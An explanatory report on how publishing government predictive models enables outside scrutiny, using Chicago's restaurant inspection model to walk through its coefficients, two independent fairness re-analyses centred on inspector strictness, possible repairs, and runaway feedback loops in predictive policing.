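# Open-sourcing government AI tools: how public scrutiny can surface problems in deployed predictive models

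## What an agency can publish, and the argument for publishing it

Open-sourcing a government AI tool means publishing its code, and sometimes the model and its data, under terms that let anyone inspect, run and reuse them. Most of the tools in this report are predictive models, which use past records to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. For example, a model might estimate how likely an inspector is to find food stored at an unsafe temperature, or how likely a benefit claim is to contain an error. Public agencies use these estimates to decide which restaurants to inspect, which claims to investigate and where to send police.

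Supporters of publication expect outsiders to find faults that the agency missed. They worry most about unfair treatment of some groups, feedback loops (in which a model's output shapes the data it later learns from) and claims of success that the evidence does not support. Chicago is an unusually well-documented test of this idea. The city published nearly everything behind the model that ranks its restaurants for inspection, and two outside teams later re-analysed it.

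### From past records to a ranked list

To build a predictive model, an agency takes several years of cases from its own files with known outcomes, describes each by a set of inputs (such as the age of a business and its last inspection result), and uses software to fit a formula that links the inputs to the outcome. Staff then enter cases whose outcomes aren't yet known, and the formula gives each one a number called a risk score.

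Staff use the score to rank cases and start with the highest. How much the order matters depends on how far down the list they get. Chicago has to inspect every restaurant eventually, so a low score there means a later visit. In a benefits office with enough investigators for only a small share of its claims, a claim with a low score may never be investigated.

### What there is to publish

Someone who wants to check such a system from outside could ask the agency for any of these:

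- A description in words of what the model is for, which inputs it uses and who acts on the score. With this an outsider can object to the purpose or to a particular input, but has to take the agency's account on trust.
- The source code, meaning the human-readable instructions that prepare the data, train the model and compute the scores. An outsider can look for programming mistakes, and for choices that the description passed over.
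- The trained model, which is the fitted result: a table of coefficients, or a file that a computer can run. An outsider can score invented cases, changing one input at a time to see how far the score moves.
- The training data, the past records from which the agency fitted the model. An outsider can fit the model again, try a different one, and compare its errors across groups.
- Outcome records after deployment, showing what inspectors or investigators found once the agency was using the scores. An outsider can test whether the promised improvement arrived.

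People usually ask for source code first, but it can be the least informative item on the list. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025), a study of discrimination by AI systems, argues that readers often learn little from code alone, because one can judge such a system only by watching it work in the real world. Citing Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, it adds that code audits work best when the reader has a clear question and a regulated field supplies a standard for the answer. A predictive model's weights come from the data, so someone who read only Chicago's training script would learn that the model takes account of alcohol licences, but not whether a licence raises or lowers the score.

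Open-sourcing also differs from three other arrangements that people sometimes call transparency. One is disclosure on request, in which an agency gives material to a particular person after a records request or a court order. The rest of the public gets nothing unless that person passes it on, and agencies often refuse such requests. According to *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on the data that auditors of algorithms need, public bodies rarely share information about their decision-making algorithms despite freedom of information laws; the Dutch government, for example, refused a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud.

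In a private audit, the agency gives access to reviewers whom it chooses or a regulator appoints. They may see far more than the agency could publish online. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the English counterpart of the French study, suggests that public bodies give researchers and civil society controlled access in secure environments, as statistical agencies already do with sensitive records about individuals. However, everyone else has to trust the auditor, and whoever grants access can also limit the questions the auditor asks.

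An algorithm register is a public list that describes the algorithms an agency uses, usually without code or data. The Netherlands keeps a national one. Registers have spread, but their entries rarely contain enough detail for a thorough check. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the registers' fields into 23 kinds of information. The registers shared a core of basic descriptive fields, but few covered risks, legal basis, appeals or external evaluation. Where a register had many fields, agencies often left fields empty. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18% of countries require any disclosure of government AI systems. A register can tell citizens that a model exists, which is a necessary start, but it does not let anyone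 re-run the model.

### Chicago's food inspection model

Chicago has over 15,000 restaurants, grocery stores and other food establishments, and about three dozen inspectors, whom the city calls sanitarians. Each inspector therefore has more than 400 establishments to cover. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) report in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* that most establishments get two unannounced visits a year, while lower-risk ones get one every year or every other year. Until July 2018, the city's food code listed 45 kinds of violation and classed 14 of them as critical, meaning an immediate health hazard. Food kept at the wrong temperature is the most common. An establishment fails inspection if it has even one critical violation.

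Most inspections turn up nothing so serious, and the city wanted to reach the serious cases sooner. Its Department of Innovation and Technology and its Department of Public Health built a model with volunteer data scientists from Allstate Insurance and help from the Civic Consulting Alliance, a local group that pairs companies with city departments. The model estimates the probability that a routine inspection will find at least one critical violation, regardless of which of the 14 it is or how many there are.

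The team trained the model on records of 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. Inspectors had cited a critical violation in 14.1% of them. The team kept another 1,637 inspections, from September and October 2014, out of the training data as a test set to measure how well the model predicts new cases.

The model has 16 inputs. Ten describe the establishment, its surroundings and the weather, including past violations, licences, time since the last visit and recent burglaries nearby. Nearly all of this data came from the city's public data portal. The other six inputs represent groups of inspectors. During development, the team noticed that the inspector's identity helped predict the result, since some inspectors cite critical violations far more often than others. The city did not want to publish data on individual employees, so it put similar inspectors together in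 six groups and named each group after a colour used for the city's rail lines (purple, blue, orange, green, yellow and brown).

### How the coefficients add up to a score

The formula that combines these inputs is a logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It does the adding on a scale other than probability, because the sum can fall below 0 or above 1 and a probability can't.

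In place of the probability p it uses the odds, p / (1 − p), which is the chance that the thing happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Odds can take any value above zero, and their natural logarithm can take any value at all, negative or positive, so a sum can never fall out of range. The model sets

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₆x₁₆

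where the x's are the 16 inputs for one establishment, the b's are the coefficients, and b₀ is a constant that is the same for every establishment. Writing z for the total on the right, one gets back to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training the model means choosing the b's. Roughly, the software looks for the values that make the recorded outcomes of the old inspections most probable. The city's slides, *Food Inspections*, show that the team used a version that also penalises large coefficients, which limits how much coincidences in the records affect the formula.

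Adding b to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by eᵇ, so each coefficient can be read as a multiplier on the odds, shown in the right-hand column below. Kannan and colleagues report the coefficients, and the multipliers are calculated from them.

| Input | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector group: purple | 1.555 | 4.74 |
| Inspector group: blue | 0.950 | 2.59 |
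| Inspector group: orange | 0.202 | 1.22 |
| Inspector group: green | −0.244 | 0.78 |
| Inspector group: yellow | −0.697 | 0.50 |
| Inspector group: brown | −1.306 | 0.27 |
| Critical violation at last inspection | 0.427 | 1.53 |
| Serious violation at last inspection | 0.302 | 1.35 |
| Licence for alcohol consumption on the premises | 0.411 | 1.51 |
| Tobacco licence | 0.171 | 1.19 |
| Business licence more than four years old | −0.164 | 0.85 |
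| Time since last inspection, per year | 0.097 | 1.10 |
| High temperature, per degree Fahrenheit | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| Burglaries nearby, per unit of intensity | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| Sanitation complaints nearby, per unit | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| Garbage cart requests nearby, per unit | −0.004 | 0.996 |

An invented restaurant in the green group had a critical violation at its last inspection, a year ago. Its licence is more than four years old, it serves alcohol, and the day's high is 70 degrees. Without the three neighbourhood inputs, its coefficients add up to −0.244 + 0.427 + 0.097 − 0.164 + 0.411 + (70 × 0.005) = 0.877. An otherwise identical neighbour with a clean record and no alcohol licence gets 0.039. The difference is 0.838, and e to the power 0.838 is about 2.3, so the first restaurant's odds of a critical violation are about 2.3 times the neighbour's. If the neighbour's probability were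 10%, the first restaurant's would be about 20%.

The constant b₀ drops out of this comparison because it is the same for both restaurants. Ranking doesn't require it, since the order of the list depends only on the differences.

The last four coefficients in the table look negligible because their inputs vary widely, while the other inputs are mostly 1 or 0. A day that is 40 degrees hotter adds 0.2 to the total, about as much as a tobacco licence. The largest differences by far are between the groups of inspectors, with a factor of about 17 between brown and purple. Both outside teams thought this was unfair, but to different people.

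Even a table this small can correct the public record. In February 2016 the city's chief data officer, Tom Schenk, explained the model to Thompson on television, in *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media*. Schenk said that places with a tobacco licence were less likely to have violations, probably because the owners were protecting a valuable licence. The published coefficient is positive, so a tobacco licence raises the score. Both could be true if tobacco sellers do well overall but somewhat worse than places with the same record, inspectors and other licences. Still, a restaurant owner who relied only on the interview would have been wrong about whether a tobacco licence raises or lowers the score.

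### The city's headline result

Before using the model, the city tested it on inspections done in the usual order. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments and found at least one critical violation at 258 of them. They reached 141 of those 258, or 55%, in the first half of the period. The analysts then used the model to score every establishment and reordered the same inspections from highest score to lowest. In that order, 178 of the 258, or 69%, fell in the first half. A random order would put about 50% there. On average, the inspections that found critical violations came 7.4 days earlier in the reordered schedule.

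The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* page and most of the press coverage claim that the model finds critical violations seven days earlier. That figure is an average from a simulation, and it holds only if an establishment that failed on one day would also have failed on the day the model picked. Kannan and colleagues give a standard deviation of 25 days, and the model moved some restaurants with critical violations to a later date.

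A second published figure is easier to misread. Route Fifty's *Using Predictive Analytics, Chicago Is a Trailblazer for Health Code Inspections* (2015) reported that the model had increased detection of critical violations by 25 percent. That figure compares 178 with 141, which are counts for only the first half of the two-month period. Over the full two months, both schedules contain the same 258 establishments. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting*, a sympathetic account from Harvard, correctly stated that the inspectors would find the same violations sooner.

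The department began using the model daily in February 2015. Every night the system recalculates the scores and produces a plain list of businesses, zip codes and predictions. The director of food protection reads the list, weighs it against other knowledge and practical constraints, and assigns visits to inspectors, who do not see the scores.

### What Chicago released, and why

The code went up on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss their work, in November 2014, according to a CityLab article quoted in Braverman (2016), *Chicago leads in predicting food safety violations*. The mayor's office formally announced the system in July 2015. By then the release contained the scripts in the order in which to run them, a snapshot of the data for training and testing, the fitted model, and a technical paper written so that readers could recompute its figures. According to the slides,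 the city's own model ran on the same code. Chicago also continued to publish its food inspection results on its data portal, which supplied the outcome records. The city mainly withheld information about individual inspectors. It also kept the timing of inspection cycles secret, since the visits have to be a surprise.

City officials gave several reasons for publishing, most of which had little to do with finding faults. In the City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (2015), the chief information officer, Brenna Berman, said that researchers, cities and the public could download everything they needed to replicate the work, that other scientists could help improve the forecasts, and that other cities could adopt the technique. In the note at the front of its repository, *Food Inspections Evaluation*, the city asks readers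 to copy the code, report bugs and send in improvements. Volunteers also cost the city little, and Route Fifty described the hope of drawing on students, hobbyists and data scientists whom the city did not employ.

The project also drew on a $1 million prize that the city had won from Bloomberg Philanthropies in 2013. *Co-creating an Open Government Data Driven Public Service* (McBride, Aavik and colleagues, 2018) reports that all software the city developed with the prize had to be open source. The paper's interviewees also said that Schenk had meant to publish the code from the start, so this condition may have changed little. Still, the condition makes Chicago's example weaker evidence than it looks of what a city will do unprompted.

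In one of their stated reasons for publishing, the analysts come close to inviting readers to find fault. A slide headed "Implicit assumptions" lists some of the model's shortcuts. The analysts recorded only whether an establishment had past violations, not how many, and they assumed that the future would resemble the past. Below the list they wrote, "Open science allows the reader to uncover any assumption!"

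### The argument for outside scrutiny

Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, of the Illinois Institute of Technology, took up that invitation and drew a short general argument from the experience. Because the city had shared its data and code, they write, people who hadn't built the model could examine its performance and assumptions. They argue that this scrutiny matters beyond restaurants because the same problems could do more damage in other government services. They consider it worthwhile even when an agency has the best intentions and has already thought about bias, feedback loops and counterfactuals (what would have happened without the model).

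The argument depends mostly on its last step, that careful agencies make mistakes too. If only careless agencies made them, the remedy would be more care. Chicago is a good test of this claim because its team was careful. The team left inspections that followed complaints out of the training data to avoid importing the complainers' biases, since researchers elsewhere had found diners more ready to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. It tested the model on months not used in training, and it used the scores to change the order of visits but not their frequency. Kannan and colleagues still raised a fairness objection to the inspector groups.

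Kannan and colleagues do not really explain why a careful team missed the problem, but the history suggests that the team was checking for something else. The builders had set out to speed up the discovery of critical violations across the city as a whole, and the model did well by that measure. Kannan and colleagues asked whether it was fair to individual restaurants. In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, a second outside team, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), were the first to analyze whether all parts of the city got their share of the earlier inspections. Raising either question takes someone with a different concern, rather than a better statistician than the city had, and an agency cannot easily find that person among its own staff.

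Insiders do catch errors. McBride and colleagues report that the first version of the Chicago model failed because the Allstate volunteers had misunderstood one of the variables, and that the two city departments cleared this up together before anything went online. The argument for publishing depends only on some faults remaining after that kind of review.

This argument shows only that publication makes scrutiny possible. Publication improves a model only if four more conditions hold, and readers can test each one against actual cases.

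How much an agency must publish depends on the question outsiders want to answer. They can tell from a coefficient table whether a tobacco licence raises the score, but not whether diners are safer. Chicago's release was generous, but Kannan and colleagues wanted to see further work on the differences between inspectors and on whether violations come and go from day to day, and both depend on data that the city does not publish. They proposed that outsiders develop a method on public or simulated data and authorised staff run it on the real records. That could work well, but the agency would still control the result.

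Publishing code exposes problems only if someone competent examines it. The code was public from November 2014, yet Kannan and colleagues described the paper they presented in 2019 as the first independent analysis of the model. Reviewers need statistics, knowledge of the programming language and some understanding of how food inspectors work, and nobody routinely pays them for the review. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party audits of AI, warns against treating the word "audit" as a magic incantation. It argues that outside auditors face serious and often debilitating obstacles, and that policy must deliberately provide for their work.

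An outside finding must be right to be useful, but outsiders make mistakes too, and they lack context that staff take for granted. Chicago's two outside teams disagree on two points about the city's model. Kannan and colleagues give the coefficient for a past critical violation as 0.427 and for a past serious one as 0.302, while Singh and colleagues give the same numbers the other way round. They also disagree about the inspector input, which Kannan and colleagues take to mean the group that last visited the restaurant and Singh and colleagues take to mean the group that carries out the visit in question. This second disagreement matters more because it determines whether the predictions reflect the strictness of a past inspector or of the next one. The city's own list of predictors includes "Inspector assigned", which favours Singh and colleagues' reading. A third party can check both points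 in the repository, which is an advantage of open publication over a private audit, where an error in the report may never be corrected.

Finally, the agency must act on what outsiders find, because publishing a model gives them information but no authority. Kannan and colleagues recommended that the health department stop using the inspector groups as a predictor and met with its staff to explain why, but nothing obliged the department to follow the advice or respond publicly.

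A well-chosen auditor with full access would be competent by selection and would have more of the material needed for a review than a public repository can provide. Opening the model to everybody allows more reviewers and makes them more independent, because the agency does not pick them or set their questions and cannot stop a second team from correcting the first. How much this is worth depends on the drawbacks of publication. These were very small in Chicago, where the records concern businesses and nearly all the data were on the city's website before anyone thought of a model. An agency whose training data consist of families' incomes and household circumstances could not simply post them, so Kannan and colleagues' argument is weakest when it moves from restaurants to the services where they expect greater harm.

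## Checking fairness

A model can work well on average and still serve some people worse than others. To check for this, an outsider reruns the published model, sorts the cases into groups and compares them on a chosen measure of equal treatment. If there is a gap, the outsider looks for the input that causes it and tests possible fixes. In Chicago, Kannan and colleagues found that the choice of inspector dominated the scores. Singh and colleagues then measured how this affected different parts of the city and tested six ways to fix it.

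### Rerunning the model

Anyone can refit the model from the City of Chicago's repository by installing free software and stepping through one script. It makes sense to reproduce the city's 7.4-day gain before testing anything else, because otherwise it is hard to tell a fault in the model from a mistake in one's own copy.

Who waits longer depends on the schedule the city builds from the scores, so the scores alone are not enough to check fairness. When the city's analysts simulated a reordered schedule, they kept the number of inspections on each day and the inspector for each visit the same. Singh and colleagues mostly followed this procedure, but they wanted more than the city's single two-month test, which included 258 inspections with a critical violation. Spread over nine parts of the city, those inspections average fewer than 30 per part, and a gap between groups that small could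 easily be due to chance.

They therefore split the whole dataset into 19 periods of 60 days, dropped three that did not have inspections throughout, and averaged their results over the other 16. They used cross-validation, testing the model on each portion of the data in turn after fitting it to the rest.

### Grouping the cases by inspector

The simplest grouping was already in the data: the city had sorted its inspectors into six groups named after colours. Kannan and colleagues calculated each group's hit rate, the share of its inspections that found a critical violation. In the training data, hit rates ranged from 2.4% for the brown group to 40.6% for the purple group.

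These differences largely determined the ranking. Purple inspectors visited 99 of the 1,637 establishments in the city's two-month test, and all 99 ranked among the first 234 by score. Inspectors cited 43 of the 99 for a critical violation but found none at the other 56.

The coefficient for the purple group of inspectors (1.555) is 2.861 higher than the one for the brown group (−1.306), which multiplies the odds of a critical violation by about 17.5. Suppose a restaurant has a 5% chance of a critical violation with an inspector in the brown group. Its odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. With an inspector in the purple group, the same restaurant's odds are 17.5 times as high, or 0.92, which is a probability of 0.92 / 1.92, or about 48%.

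A restaurant's own record cannot make up a difference of that size. A restaurant with both a critical and a serious violation at its last inspection, an alcohol licence and a tobacco licence scores 1.311 higher in log-odds than one with none of these. But if the first restaurant has a brown inspector and the second a purple one, the second scores 1.55 higher, or 4.7 times the odds, with everything else equal.

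Kannan and colleagues consider this unfair to restaurants, which don't choose their inspectors. The city wants to find dangerous kitchens, and a stricter inspector doesn't make a kitchen more dangerous. One could defend the model if its only job were to predict citations, since purple inspectors did issue them at 43% of their establishments.

Kannan and colleagues' own table, together with the City of Chicago's list of predictors, supports Singh and colleagues' reading that the input refers to the inspector on the present visit, over Kannan and colleagues' reading that it refers to the inspector on the last one. The table gives the number of inspections each group performed. These numbers add up to 17,075, the exact number of training records, as they should if each record lists the group that did that inspection.

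It is less clear which inspector's data the system uses day to day. Thompson reports that the director of food protection uses the scores to assign inspectors, so a restaurant may need a score before it has an inspector. The city's slides, *Food Inspections*, show that inspector data also feeds the current scores, but not which inspector's data is used when none has been assigned. If the system uses the restaurant's most recent inspector, Kannan and colleagues' description would fit the daily version. Their objection holds either way, because restaurants don't choose their past or future inspectors.

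### Two measures of equal treatment

Comparing whole districts takes a more explicit standard, because districts differ in how many restaurants have violations. Singh and colleagues began with two common measures for models that give a yes-or-no prediction. Write Ŷ = 1 when the model flags a case, Y = 1 when the case really has the outcome, and A for the group it belongs to. The vertical bar means "given". Demographic parity requires that

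P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

so the model must flag the same share of cases in both groups. Equal opportunity requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

so it must flag the same share of the cases that really have the outcome.

Two hypothetical districts, north and south, have 100 restaurants each. Twenty restaurants in the north have a critical violation, and ten in the south do. If the model flags 30 restaurants in each district, it satisfies demographic parity. But if those it flags include 16 of the 20 with violations in the north and only 5 of the 10 in the south, it fails equal opportunity, because it catches 80% of the restaurants with violations in the north and 50% in the south.

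Neither formula fits Chicago directly, because the city eventually inspects everyone and the model affects only the order. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the flag with a waiting time T, the number of days from the start of the period to the visit. With E for an average, demographic parity becomes

E[T | A = a] = E[T | A = b]

for every pair of groups a and b: restaurants in each group wait equally long on average. Equal opportunity becomes

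E[T | A = a, Y = 1] = E[T | A = b, Y = 1]

so inspectors take equally long, on average, to reach the restaurants where they find a critical violation. Singh and colleagues gave more weight to equal opportunity, since the city built the model to find critical violations sooner.

A good enough model could shorten detection times in every district at once, but it could not do the same for waits. The number of visits per day stays the same, so the average wait over all restaurants cannot change, and visiting one district's restaurants earlier means visiting another's later.

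### Comparing parts of the city

Singh and colleagues used ZIP codes to place each restaurant in one of Chicago's nine "sides". Under the order inspectors actually followed, every side had a detection time close to the citywide average. Under the model's order, detection was faster than average in four sides and slower in five. In two of those five, inspectors would have reached critical violations at least ten days later than average.

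Singh and colleagues measured each side against the average of the same schedule, so the ten days are a delay relative to an average that the model had already made earlier. If the gain over the 16 periods was close to the 7.4 days in the city's own test, a side ten days behind the new average would wait two or three days longer than before, while people elsewhere would gain well over a week.

Waits for all inspections showed much the same pattern as waits for critical violations. If the model had been identifying the dangerous kitchens within a district, detection times there would have fallen much more than waiting times in general. Singh and colleagues concluded that a large part of the favoured districts' gain came from moving all their inspections earlier.

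### Tracing the gap to the inspectors

The coefficients pointed to the inspector groups, so Singh and colleagues compared waiting times by group. In the original order, average waiting times were about the same for all six groups. In the model's order, purple inspections came first and brown ones last, with the other groups between them in order of hit rate.

This becomes a difference between districts because inspectors do not work all over the city. In their paper's appendix, Singh and colleagues count each group's inspections on each side of the city. The table below shows these counts as shares. Its last column, calculated from the same counts, gives the percentage of inspections that would end in a critical citation if every group kept its citywide hit rate wherever it worked.

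| Side of the city | Inspections | By the purple or blue group | By the brown group | Hit rate expected from the mix of inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3,143 | 46% | 2% | 18% |
| Far North | 3,434 | 38% | 8% | 18% |
| South | 1,020 | 35% | 5% | 16% |
| Far Southeast | 716 | 22% | 3% | 16% |
| Central | 3,489 | 22% | 0.3% | 15% |
| Far Southwest | 973 | 18% | 35% | 11% |
| Southwest | 1,799 | 7% | 27% | 11% |
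| West | 2,989 | 12% | 14% | 10% |
| Northwest | 1,256 | 5% | 30% | 9% |

Singh and colleagues found that the North and Far North sides, at the top, gained most from the model's order. They describe the bottom four as disadvantaged.

The table doesn't rule out the possibility that inspectors in the brown group find few violations because restaurants in the Northwest are cleaner. Singh and colleagues could test this because inspectors from different groups had visited most establishments over the years. For each pair of groups, they looked at restaurants that one group had inspected right after the other, and counted how often only one of the two visits produced a critical violation.

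When a purple inspector followed a brown one, the purple inspector was far more likely to be the only one of the two to cite a critical violation. The purple inspector also tended to be the one who found something when the order was reversed, so it is unlikely that restaurants simply getting better or worse between visits explains the difference. The pattern held by degrees across all six groups. Hit rates also barely changed when Singh and colleagues counted only restaurants that more than one group had visited. Purple's rate was 40.2%, compared with 40.8% for all its inspections, and brown's stayed at 2.5%.

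This is strong evidence that the inspectors drive the gap. It agrees with a study, cited by Kannan and colleagues, of 167,574 restaurant inspections in Tennessee, which found wide variation among 190 inspectors who had each done at least 100. However, the comparison between purple and brown is geographically narrow, because most restaurants that saw both groups must be in the Far North, the only side where both worked in any number.

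### Race, income and price

Chicago is highly segregated, so Singh and colleagues expected the gap between districts to show up as a gap between racial groups. The inspection records don't include customers' race, so the team used census estimates for the small area around each restaurant. If 60% of the residents there were Hispanic, the restaurant's wait had a weight of 0.6 in the average for Hispanic residents.

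The model's order favoured areas with many White or Black residents and delayed inspections in mainly Hispanic areas, but the differences were much smaller than those between districts. People earning under $15,000 benefited least and people earning over $90,000 benefited most, but the margins of error were too wide to support a conclusion. Singh and colleagues treat both analyses as essentially null results. They also compared restaurants by their price level on the review site Yelp. The most expensive restaurants seemed to benefit most, but that category contained only 92 inspections.

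These results do not rule out that the model was unfair to some racial or economic groups. The method assumes that a restaurant's customers live nearby, which is a poor guess for a restaurant near offices or one that people cross the city to visit. Singh and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the schedule was fair to these groups or their method failed to detect unfairness.

### Retraining the model

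Kannan and colleagues had advised dropping the inspector groups from the model, so Singh and colleagues first fitted the same kind of model without them. The gaps between inspector groups shrank, but the purple group's inspections still came earliest and the brown group's latest. The gaps between districts did not clearly improve.

Some of the information in the dropped input remains, because other inputs are correlated with it. Singh and colleagues attribute the result to these correlations but don't say which inputs matter most. Past violations are a likely candidate, since a restaurant in a strict inspector's territory is more likely to have one on file. The three neighbourhood inputs also differ by district, as the inspectors do. A model fitted without the inspector groups can give these inputs extra weight to compensate.

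The team then tried three published methods for training fairer models:

- Zafar and colleagues' method limits the covariance between the model's output and the inspector group, meaning how far the two may rise and fall together. Brown inspections moved to almost exactly the average detection time, and the four disadvantaged sides improved considerably. The North and Far North ended up slightly later than average.
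- Rezaei and colleagues' method accepts only two groups, so Singh and colleagues merged purple, blue and orange into one and green, yellow and brown into the other. Nothing then prevented the model from delaying orange inspections in favour of purple ones. The results were less equal between inspector groups than under the covariance limit, although the two methods came closer for districts.
- Krishnaswamy and colleagues' method needs no list of groups. It combines several models so that any group, named or not, does well in proportion to how it would have done under the model that suited it best. The results resembled those of the covariance limit.

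Singh and colleagues tried a range of settings for the first two methods and kept the fairest, which gave those methods a good chance to succeed. But substantial differences between districts remained under every method.

### Changing how the scores are used

The two other repairs kept the city's model unchanged. In one, Singh and colleagues set the inspector inputs to zero when calculating the scores, as if nobody had yet assigned an inspector. The city had estimated the other coefficients with the inspectors included, so those coefficients did not absorb the inspectors' effect. But past violations and neighbourhood conditions still differ between territories. Purple stayed the most favoured group and brown the least, with gaps about as large as under Krishnaswamy and colleagues' method.

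The method that worked best kept the full scores but used them only to sort visits within each inspector group. The table below shows this with six invented visits, one a day, three by the purple group and three by the brown group. The percentages are risk scores.

| Day | Original order | Sorted across the city | Sorted within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brown, 3% | Purple, 60% | Brown, 8% |
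| 2 | Purple, 40% | Purple, 45% | Purple, 60% |
| 3 | Brown, 8% | Purple, 40% | Brown, 5% |
| 4 | Purple, 60% | Brown, 8% | Purple, 45% |
| 5 | Brown, 5% | Brown, 5% | Brown, 3% |
| 6 | Purple, 45% | Brown, 3% | Purple, 40% |

Sorting across the city gives purple restaurants an average wait of two days and brown ones five. Sorting within each group keeps the averages at the original four days for purple and three for brown, because each group keeps its original days and only the order of its restaurants changes. The inspector coefficient no longer affects the order, since it adds the same amount to every restaurant on the same list. Other inputs that differ between territories can still move a restaurant up its own list, but they can't move one group's list ahead of another's. Removing the inspector input instead would not guarantee this, because those other inputs could still move one group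 ahead in a citywide sort.

In the real data, the large differences between the purple and brown groups became negligible, and the gap between the North and Northwest sides closed. This repair also resolves much of Kannan and colleagues' objection, because a restaurant competes for an early visit only with others whose inspectors are about equally strict. Singh and colleagues would have preferred to sort each inspector's list separately, but the city had published only the six groups. City staff could do this because they know which inspector made each visit.

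Fairness had a price in speed. To compare the options, Singh and colleagues took the average detection time μ for each schedule, along with the average μᵢ for each of the n groups, and added up the distances between them:

d = |μ₁ − μ| + |μ₂ − μ| + … + |μₙ − μ|

A d of zero means that every group's critical violations are found equally fast. In a plot of d, divided by the number of groups, against μ, the original order was the fairest and the slowest. The city's schedule was the fastest and the least fair to the inspector groups. Both changes to how the model was used were on or near the frontier, the set of options where neither speed nor fairness can be improved without worsening the other. When districts were compared, all the retrained models were far from the frontier, so some other option, or a mixture of options, was both faster and fairer.

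Singh and colleagues do not say whether scoring without inspectors or sorting within groups is better. The city would have to decide how much speed to give up for equality. It may give up less than the plot suggests, because some of the city's gain came from first sending the inspectors who write more citations. The schedules were simulated, so they might not work in practice.

### What the comparison leaves open

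Demographic parity and equal opportunity gave similar results in Chicago, so the choice between them made little difference. Elsewhere they can conflict. Suppose restaurants in one district have twice as many critical violations as those in other districts, and a model perfectly identifies the restaurants with violations. Inspectors will visit that district earlier on average, which violates demographic parity, even if they reach restaurants with violations equally fast in every district, which satisfies equal opportunity. Whether that schedule is fair depends on whether each district deserves the same attention or attention should follow danger, and publishing more data would not settle that disagreement.

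The result also depends on whose interests the analysis counts. Kannan and colleagues consider the harm to a restaurant with a purple inspector, which gets a high risk score that it may not deserve. Singh and colleagues focus on the people who live near that restaurant, who benefit because inspectors check their food sooner. Both views are accurate. Singh and colleagues chose the customers because the health department inspects restaurants to protect the public. That seems the better starting point, but restaurant owners could reasonably reply that they are the ones who fail the inspection.

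The hardest problem is that Y, which equals 1 in all these formulas when an inspector cites a critical violation, is an imperfect sign of danger. Some inspectors may explain a problem to the owner and see it fixed on the spot instead of writing it up. An early visit from such an inspector protects diners just as well but adds nothing to the equal opportunity measure. Singh and colleagues think some restaurants without a critical violation from a brown inspector probably deserve more scrutiny than many that have one from a purple inspector.

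This could greatly affect the size of the gap. If restaurants in brown territory had critical violations at the citywide rate of about 14%, inspectors there would be recording fewer than one in five of them. The measure would miss the rest, along with the extra days that diners were exposed to them. Even consistent citations might not track illness well. Singh and colleagues cite a Seattle-area study in which restaurants with poor inspection scores were more likely to have outbreaks, and another from Miami-Dade County that found no such link. A health department could learn more by sending strict and lenient inspectors to the same kitchens on the same day, an experiment that outsiders cannot arrange.

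## Checking for feedback loops

Violation records show what inspectors wrote down, which can differ from what was wrong in the kitchen. The gap can widen when an agency uses a model to decide where its inspectors go, because the model's past scores then affect which violations get recorded.

A feedback loop forms when officials use risk scores to choose where to look for violations, and the agency then adds what they find to the training data and refits the model. Officials can record violations only in the places they visit, so a district that receives extra visits ends up with extra violations on file. Its scores then rise and it receives still more visits, even if violations are just as common elsewhere. If nobody visits a district, the agency gets no evidence that its low score was wrong.

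*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents phone in. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the police went, so a model that uses many of them is more prone to feedback loops.

### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues studied the loop with an urn model. In their model, a police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds one ball for each past recorded incident, marked with its district. Each morning the officer draws a ball, visits the district marked on it and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball for that district.

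Write n_A and n_B for the number of balls, and λ_A and λ_B for the true chance that a visit turns up a crime. The officer visits A with probability n_A / (n_A + n_B), so the chance that the day adds a record for A is

λ_A × n_A / (n_A + n_B)

and A's expected share of new records is

λ_A n_A / (λ_A n_A + λ_B n_B).

Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, and a visit to either has a 10% chance of finding some. The file starts with six records from A and four from B, perhaps because officers used to patrol A more. On the first day, the chance of a new record is 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% for A and 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% for B. New records therefore tend to have the same 60:40 ratio as the old ones, and seem to confirm it.

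The ratio can still drift, because a few lucky finds early on change where the officer goes next. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. Starting from six and four, that value averages 60%, but anything from 45% to 75% is common, and B ends up with the majority about one time in four. Running the process longer does not bring the share to 50%, even though the districts are the same.

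The outcome is more extreme if the rates differ slightly. Suppose a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of police to match its share of crime, so B would get 11/21 of the visits, or 52.4%. The table shows what the update rule does instead.

| B's share of records so far | B's expected share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
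| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

The right-hand figure is always higher, so B's share keeps rising. The process settles only when B receives every visit, and Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1.

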